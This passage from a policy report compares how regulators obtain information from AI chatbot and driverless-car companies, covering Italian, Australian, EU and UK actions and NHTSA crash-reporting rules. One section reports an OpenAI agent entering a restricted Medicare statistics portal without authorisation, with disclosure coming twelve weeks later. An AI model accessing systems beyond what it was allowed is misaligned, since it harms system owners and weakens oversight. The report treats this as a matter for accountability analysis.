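The judgment also made OpenAI's answers harder for the public to find. They had become public when the Garante included them in its published decision, with some passages removed. The Garante's own page now shows only a notice that it has temporarily removed the text, though copies are available elsewhere.

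A company without an EU base gets no such protection. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the company had been late in writing its privacy assessment and appointing an EU representative. A representative is only a contact point, so appointing one doesn't move a case to another country.

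### X and the Australian notices

In February 2023 Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, sent transparency notices to Twitter, Google and three other companies about how they dealt with child sexual abuse material. Before the reply was due, Elon Musk merged Twitter into another of his companies, X Corp. X answered some questions, gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to others and left several blank, including those on how quickly it responded to reports of abuse and what it did to detect abuse in live streams. Inman Grant fined X A$610,500 and gave Google a formal warning for its generic answers to some specific questions.

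X refused to pay and went to court. It argued that the Commissioner had sent her notice to Twitter, which no longer existed, so nobody had a duty to complete the answer. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025. Twitter had merged into X under Nevada law, which transfers a company's liabilities to the one that absorbs it, and the judges held that those liabilities included the duty to answer.

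This ruling could be useful against AI companies, which often reorganise. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI less than a year later. If Tern received an Australian notice and then merged with Quill, the merged company would probably still have to answer it. The Italian and Australian courts reached very different results after a company changed its structure mid-case, but they were applying different rules, since the Rome court decided which regulator could act and the Australian judges decided which company had to answer the notice.

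The litigation did little to supply the missing answers. The appeal ended almost two and a half years after the notice, and by then X had a different owner and a different staff, so the answers would have been out of date. The public got its information from the Commissioner's October 2023 summary. X had admitted that the share of abuse material it detected before anyone reported it fell from 90 to 75 per cent in the three months after Musk took over, though it said the figure had since improved. The summary also listed the questions X had left unanswered.

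Later notices dealt with AI directly. In response to one from March 2024, Google disclosed that over about eleven months it had received 258 user reports of suspected terrorist or extremist material made with its Gemini model, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. These figures count complaints, not confirmed cases. Google was checking Gemini's output against known images of child abuse but not against known terrorist material.

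In October 2025 the Australian Commissioner sent notices to four companies that offer AI companions: Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI. She asked how they protected children from sexual conversations and from encouragement to harm themselves. The month before, the US Federal Trade Commission had put similar questions to seven of the biggest firms, including Character Technologies but not the other three, which run smaller services.

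### Grok and the order to keep documents

Around the start of 2026, X users got the platform's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On Monday 5 January, Ofcom demanded an explanation from X by that Friday. X met the deadline, but Ofcom did not publish the reply. It evidently did not reassure Ofcom, which opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

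In February Ofcom said it had sent X binding notices and expected to spend months gathering evidence. It said it was investigating X and not xAI, which ran Grok as a separate app, because the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it does certain things, such as letting users share content with each other, searching several websites or producing pornography. Ofcom may therefore be able to regulate a model on a social network but only some uses of the same model in a separate app.

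The European Commission began by ordering X, on 8 January, to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, extending an earlier order about X's recommendation algorithms. Such an order doesn't give officials any information by itself, but it preserves evidence they may ask for later. Many companies delete staff messages automatically after a few months. If Tern deleted them after 90 days and the Commission asked in June about a decision made in January, Tern could truthfully answer that it had nothing left. An order in the first week prevents this, and makes any later deletion a breach that officials can prove without knowing what the messages contained.

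On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before releasing them. The Act requires this for features likely to have a critical effect on a platform's risks. If the report was late or missing, X could be in breach even if it now answers every question about the images.

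Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) followed in February, announcing an inquiry into the creation and publication of these images. It said it had notified X's Irish company the day before. According to GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm*, the commission will examine whether X complied with several GDPR rules, including those on privacy assessments. The one-stop shop helps the regulator here, because X has long had its EU base in Dublin and can't easily dispute that Ireland is in charge.

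French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation, rather than relying on X to search its own files. The privacy and online safety regulators also have inspection powers, but much of the information they want about Grok is probably stored on computers in the United States.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a restricted website that holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, twelve weeks later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). The company described the agent as a research model and said its review had found no evidence that the agent had reached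 the records of individual patients or clients.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach about two weeks later in a speech at the United Nations. He said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable*, reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

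Australian law does not appear to have required OpenAI to report the incident, though its silence looks bad. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report a data breach to the privacy commissioner and the people affected if the breach is likely to cause them serious harm. That duty falls on the organisation holding the information, which here was Services Australia, and the files apparently contained no personal information anyway. Australia's rules on critical infrastructure also put the duty to report a cyberattack on the operator of the system under attack. Criminal law punishes unauthorised access but doesn't require the intruder to report it. The law firm Sparke Helmore calls AI models that enter systems without human intervention a new and evolving category of risk. The existing reporting duties were written for criminal intruders, who would never report themselves.

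The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 probably would not have helped either, because viewing some unpublished statistics does too little harm to count as a reportable incident.

The duty to report therefore lay with the one party that didn't know. In 2023, when the bug exposed its own customers' data, OpenAI notified the Irish regulator within 72 hours because the GDPR required it to. In 2026, with no such deadline, Australia waited twelve weeks to be told. Part of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed, but a reporting duty that began when the developer became aware would allow for that. The developer should have to tell the system's owner as well as a regulator, since only the owner can fix the vulnerability and check the system's logs.

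### Which methods worked

Deadlines affected the timing of companies' replies more than the content. OpenAI took 45 days each time and supplied useful material. X met Ofcom's four-day deadline and still faced an investigation. DeepSeek replied more than two weeks before its deadline, but its letter answered none of the questions. Deadlines seem to work on companies that have already decided to stay in the market and want a reasonable relationship with the regulator.

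Blocking a service was more effective at getting companies to change their products than at getting information from them. OpenAI met Italy's first conditions within a month of the order, but gave detailed answers about training data only after ChatGPT returned. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X two notices about Grok in early January 2026, and X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator blocked Grok on 11 January and restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards. DeepSeek also took corrective measures and made data protection commitments before its service returned to Italy, according to ECC-Net Italia, although its website had stayed available just after the order against it.

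The public learned things from press reports that no regulator had obtained. OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. According to Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks that the agents were targeting the site. The Australian notices combine compulsion with publicity, which may be why even X's incomplete reply was informative. The Commissioner can publish the fact that a company left a question blank, whereas only the regulator would see a blank in a confidential reply.

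Litigation mostly settled who had to answer, or to whom. In Italy and Australia it took years and yielded few new facts about how the companies' products worked. It worked much faster in Ireland in August 2024, when the Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May and August, and it later made the commitment permanent. But the regulator had asked for a halt, which a company can agree to quickly, and not for an account of what X had done with the posts.

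### Blocking and the people who use the service

One objection to blocking a service is that it punishes users for what the company did. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023, the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the regulator's decision disproportionate. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. It found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for ways round the ban also rose, so some of the recovery may have come from people evading it.

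A regulator could reply that the loss was short and that OpenAI could end it by meeting the conditions, which it did. People who have never used a chatbot also have an interest, because its training data includes information about them and they can't protect themselves by choosing another product. For them, gaining a way to object may have been worth a month without ChatGPT.

A ban puts pressure on a company only if it wants to come back. OpenAI sold subscriptions in Italy, so it had good reason to settle. DeepSeek had just told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy, so a ban gave it less reason to settle, at least at first. Italians who stopped using DeepSeek because of the order lost a free chatbot, and the company had not explained in its reply what it did with their data.

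The Irish case suggests that a regulator seeking answers about training data might do better to suspend the training before it suspends the service. X's users could keep talking to Grok while X lost the use of their posts for training, so most of the burden fell on the company. Suspending training wouldn't have worked against the fake nude images, because the service was causing the harm and every day of delay produced more victims.

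## Driverless car companies and the crash details they withheld

Road safety officials are better able than privacy regulators to check what a company tells them, because a crash usually leaves a damaged car, a police report and witnesses. A privacy regulator that gets a vague answer about training data often has nothing to compare it with. Road safety officials have also demanded operating details from developers of driving software since 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

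### The standing order on crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions about vehicle safety. It used that power in June 2021 to issue a standing order on crashes. The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order binds every company on an attached list, including carmakers such as Ford and Honda, software suppliers, and robotaxi operators. Because NHTSA names the companies, it doesn't need a threshold like the count of training operations in California's SB 53.

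The order covers two kinds of software. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and brake while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash on a public road if the software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because its software handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

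| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck took a vehicle away, but nothing worse happened | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage probably exceeded $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage was smaller, but the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

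The five days begin when the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice even if nobody at the company has verified it. A car company therefore can't delay the deadline by investigating slowly. It has to file what it knows and send updates when important facts change. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the period for reporting an AI incident starts only when the company knows its model was involved.

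The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules by giving companies five days to report the most serious crashes, which they previously had to report within one day and again after ten. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of crashes in which a driver assistance car needed towing but nothing worse happened. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", as quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The longer deadline probably does little harm, since a report written after five days is likely to contain better facts. Dropping the tow-aways loses more information, because a crash can wreck a car without setting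 off an air bag.

NHTSA reads everything it receives and publishes most of it. A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written description of the crash. In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the specific words it wants to hide from the public and justify the claim in a separate letter.

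The penalty for failing to report fully or truthfully is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, penalties would reach that limit in about 5,000 days for one missing report, or 50 days for a hundred.

### What Cruise told officials

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. According to Cruise, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise could reasonably blame the other driver for the collisions, but not for the dragging.

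By the next morning Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's detailed notes on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. They planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", but the connection kept failing and the video froze. Cruise's staff "remained silent" about what officials probably couldn't see, according to the law firm's report, quoted in OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Staff didn't mention the dragging even in meetings where the whole video played, and two people who had seen the video said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

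The written report to NHTSA caused Cruise more legal trouble than the meetings. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, says that Cruise's summary in a morning video call on 3 October left out the dragging, and that the part of the video showing it didn't play. The narrative in the one-day report Cruise filed that afternoon also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the narrative, even in its ten-day report.

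California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said Cruise first showed its officials a video that ended when the car stopped. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, which it received on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, in part because it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

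The DMV discovered the omission because it and another agency compared what they knew. If confidentiality rules had stopped the other agency from discussing the crash, California might have relied on Cruise's version for much longer.

### What the omission cost Cruise

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
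| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of supervision |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in California, and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The final penalty was much closer to Cruise's offer. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise disclosed that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Products Liability Law Reporter lists the order's other terms, including a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings with NHTSA.

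The fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. By then, Cruise had replaced most of its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. The crash alone would have caused some of this damage, so nobody can say how much the omission added. But for a company deciding whether to hide a bad result, losing its permit is a bigger risk than the fines.

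People still disagree about whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that it didn't and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Prosecutors deferred the case partly because Cruise had published the firm's findings, made witnesses available and handed over some privileged documents.

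The law firm worked for Cruise, which is a reason for caution, but its account is believable. Staff focused on blaming the other driver could have written a misleading narrative without ever agreeing to hide the dragging. Whether they meant to hide it matters less to a regulator than it might seem. Cruise had supplied the video, but that didn't excuse leaving the worst part out of the written account. The prosecutors' case was helped because the form specifically required post-crash details. If it had required only "a description of the crash", Cruise could have argued that its answer was complete.

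### Tesla's redactions and Waymo's data

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. In the crash data NHTSA published over the following months, Tesla had marked essentially all of each crash narrative as confidential, while Waymo left its narratives readable. A Waymo entry could show, for example, that the car had stopped at a red light and another driver had hit it from behind. Tesla's entries gave the date, place and damage, but not how the crash happened.

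The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the hidden fields, and Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to compare the performance of its software versions. That is a fair reason to hide the version field, although customers might want to make the same comparison. But the argument is weak when applied to a whole narrative, since a sentence about a car turning left into a parked van reveals very little about how the software works. In its standing order, NHTSA also tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow.

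Tesla's redactions kept the crash narratives from the public but not from NHTSA. Tesla also filed numerous crash reports months after the crashes, which kept information from the agency at least for a time. NHTSA opened an audit over the delays in August 2025. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

In January 2026 Tesla got about five more weeks to answer NHTSA's questions about cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights, while using its Full Self-Driving assistance software. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day, which works out to about 28 days. NHTSA could at least check that explanation with arithmetic, though it might also have asked why Tesla couldn't assign more people to the job.

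Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, along with crash data that outsiders can download and match to its NHTSA reports. The mileage is important because the standing order requires companies to report crashes but not distances. A company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with five if it drives a hundred times as far. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo calculates its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison, but researchers can repeat it with different assumptions, which they can't do for a company that publishes neither its mileage nor its crash narratives.

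### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Even Waymo's data omits dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into San Francisco Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way, according to its recall report to NHTSA (Waymo, 2026). A company committee restricted freeway driving after meeting the next day. Waymo said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" (The American Bazaar, 2026), but it didn't publish details of the incidents at the time, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

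No car hit anything, so the standing order required no crash report. The public learned more in June, when Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. According to Potter, the company's recall report described more than a dozen such incursions.

The cars returned to freeways in late July and early August with new software. On 5 November three of them entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video spread online. In *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, Barmann (2026) wondered whether the cars could recognise police vehicles whose lights weren't flashing.

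On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the software can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has set no timetable for its decision.

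A permit makes it much easier for a regulator to ask for information. The EU's AI Office has to explain why it needs each additional piece of information from a developer, while the DMV can wait until Waymo produces enough evidence to convince it. The drawback is that Waymo chooses the evidence. Its summer software update was supposed to solve the same problem, so the DMV should insist on tests with road closures that Waymo's engineers haven't seen.

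On 6 November, NHTSA also opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether a December 2025 recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Austin's school district had caught many of the earlier violations on cameras fitted to its buses, so officials didn't have to rely on Waymo to find them. Since July, California police have also been able to issue notices to driverless car companies for traffic violations, under rules described in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

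### A crash form for chatbots

Much of the standing order would work for general-purpose models. A regulator could name the developers it covers, count the deadline from when a developer first hears an allegation, and publish all but a few fields. It could also punish an omission as severely as a false statement. The table adapts the crash form to Tern, the invented chatbot company, and shows who else might be able to check each answer.

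| Crash form | Equivalent for Tern | Who else could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Model version, instructions and filters in use | Usually nobody |
| Was the software on in the last 30 seconds? | Which steps did the model take, and which did a person take? | The victim, if an agent attacked its computers |
| Was the car in conditions it was designed for? | Did Tern permit this use? | The customer, in part |
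| Injuries and damage | The same | Hospitals, police and the victim |
| Did an air bag open? | Did a safeguard detect the problem or stop it? | Usually nobody |
| What happened before, during and after the crash? | What happened before, during and after the failure, including anything the model did next? | The victim, in part |

The last row should prevent an omission like Cruise's. Under the form, Tern would commit a breach if it reported that its agent had broken into a hospital's computers but left out that the agent had then copied patient files.

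The form would also need a section for near misses, or it would leave out incidents like Waymo's on freeways. California already collects something similar from companies that test driverless cars. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced the latest annual figures on how far test cars drove and how often safety drivers took over because of a technical failure or another concern. Tern could report how many hours its agents worked and how often staff had to stop them.

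Counting incidents would be harder for Tern than for Waymo. A crash involves physical contact, so people can usually agree on whether one happened, but it is less obvious whether a chatbot's advice was dangerous. There might also be far too many incidents to report individually. If a hundred conversations a day went badly, Tern would have to file 36,500 reports a year. It would make more sense for Tern to report monthly totals, supply a random sample of the conversations, and write a full report only when someone suffered serious harm.

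In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, beside a road in Florida. When her family sued, Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash. An expert working for the family recovered the data from the car's computer, along with evidence that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found its copy and said it had made an honest mistake. In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

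The family could challenge Tesla's answer because they had access to the wreck. If Tern's chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, his parents may find the conversation on his phone, but they won't find the filter's records or the internal warnings that staff ignored. If the chatbot helps someone plan a poisoning that never happens, there may be no victim to complain and no trace outside Tern's logs. Hacking victims are better placed because they have their own logs, but Australia still learned about the Medicare intrusion only when OpenAI disclosed it twelve weeks later.

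NHTSA can often examine a damaged car months after a crash, but chatbot logs are unavailable to regulators once Tern deletes them. A reporting rule for chatbots would therefore have to specify which logs Tern keeps and for how long.
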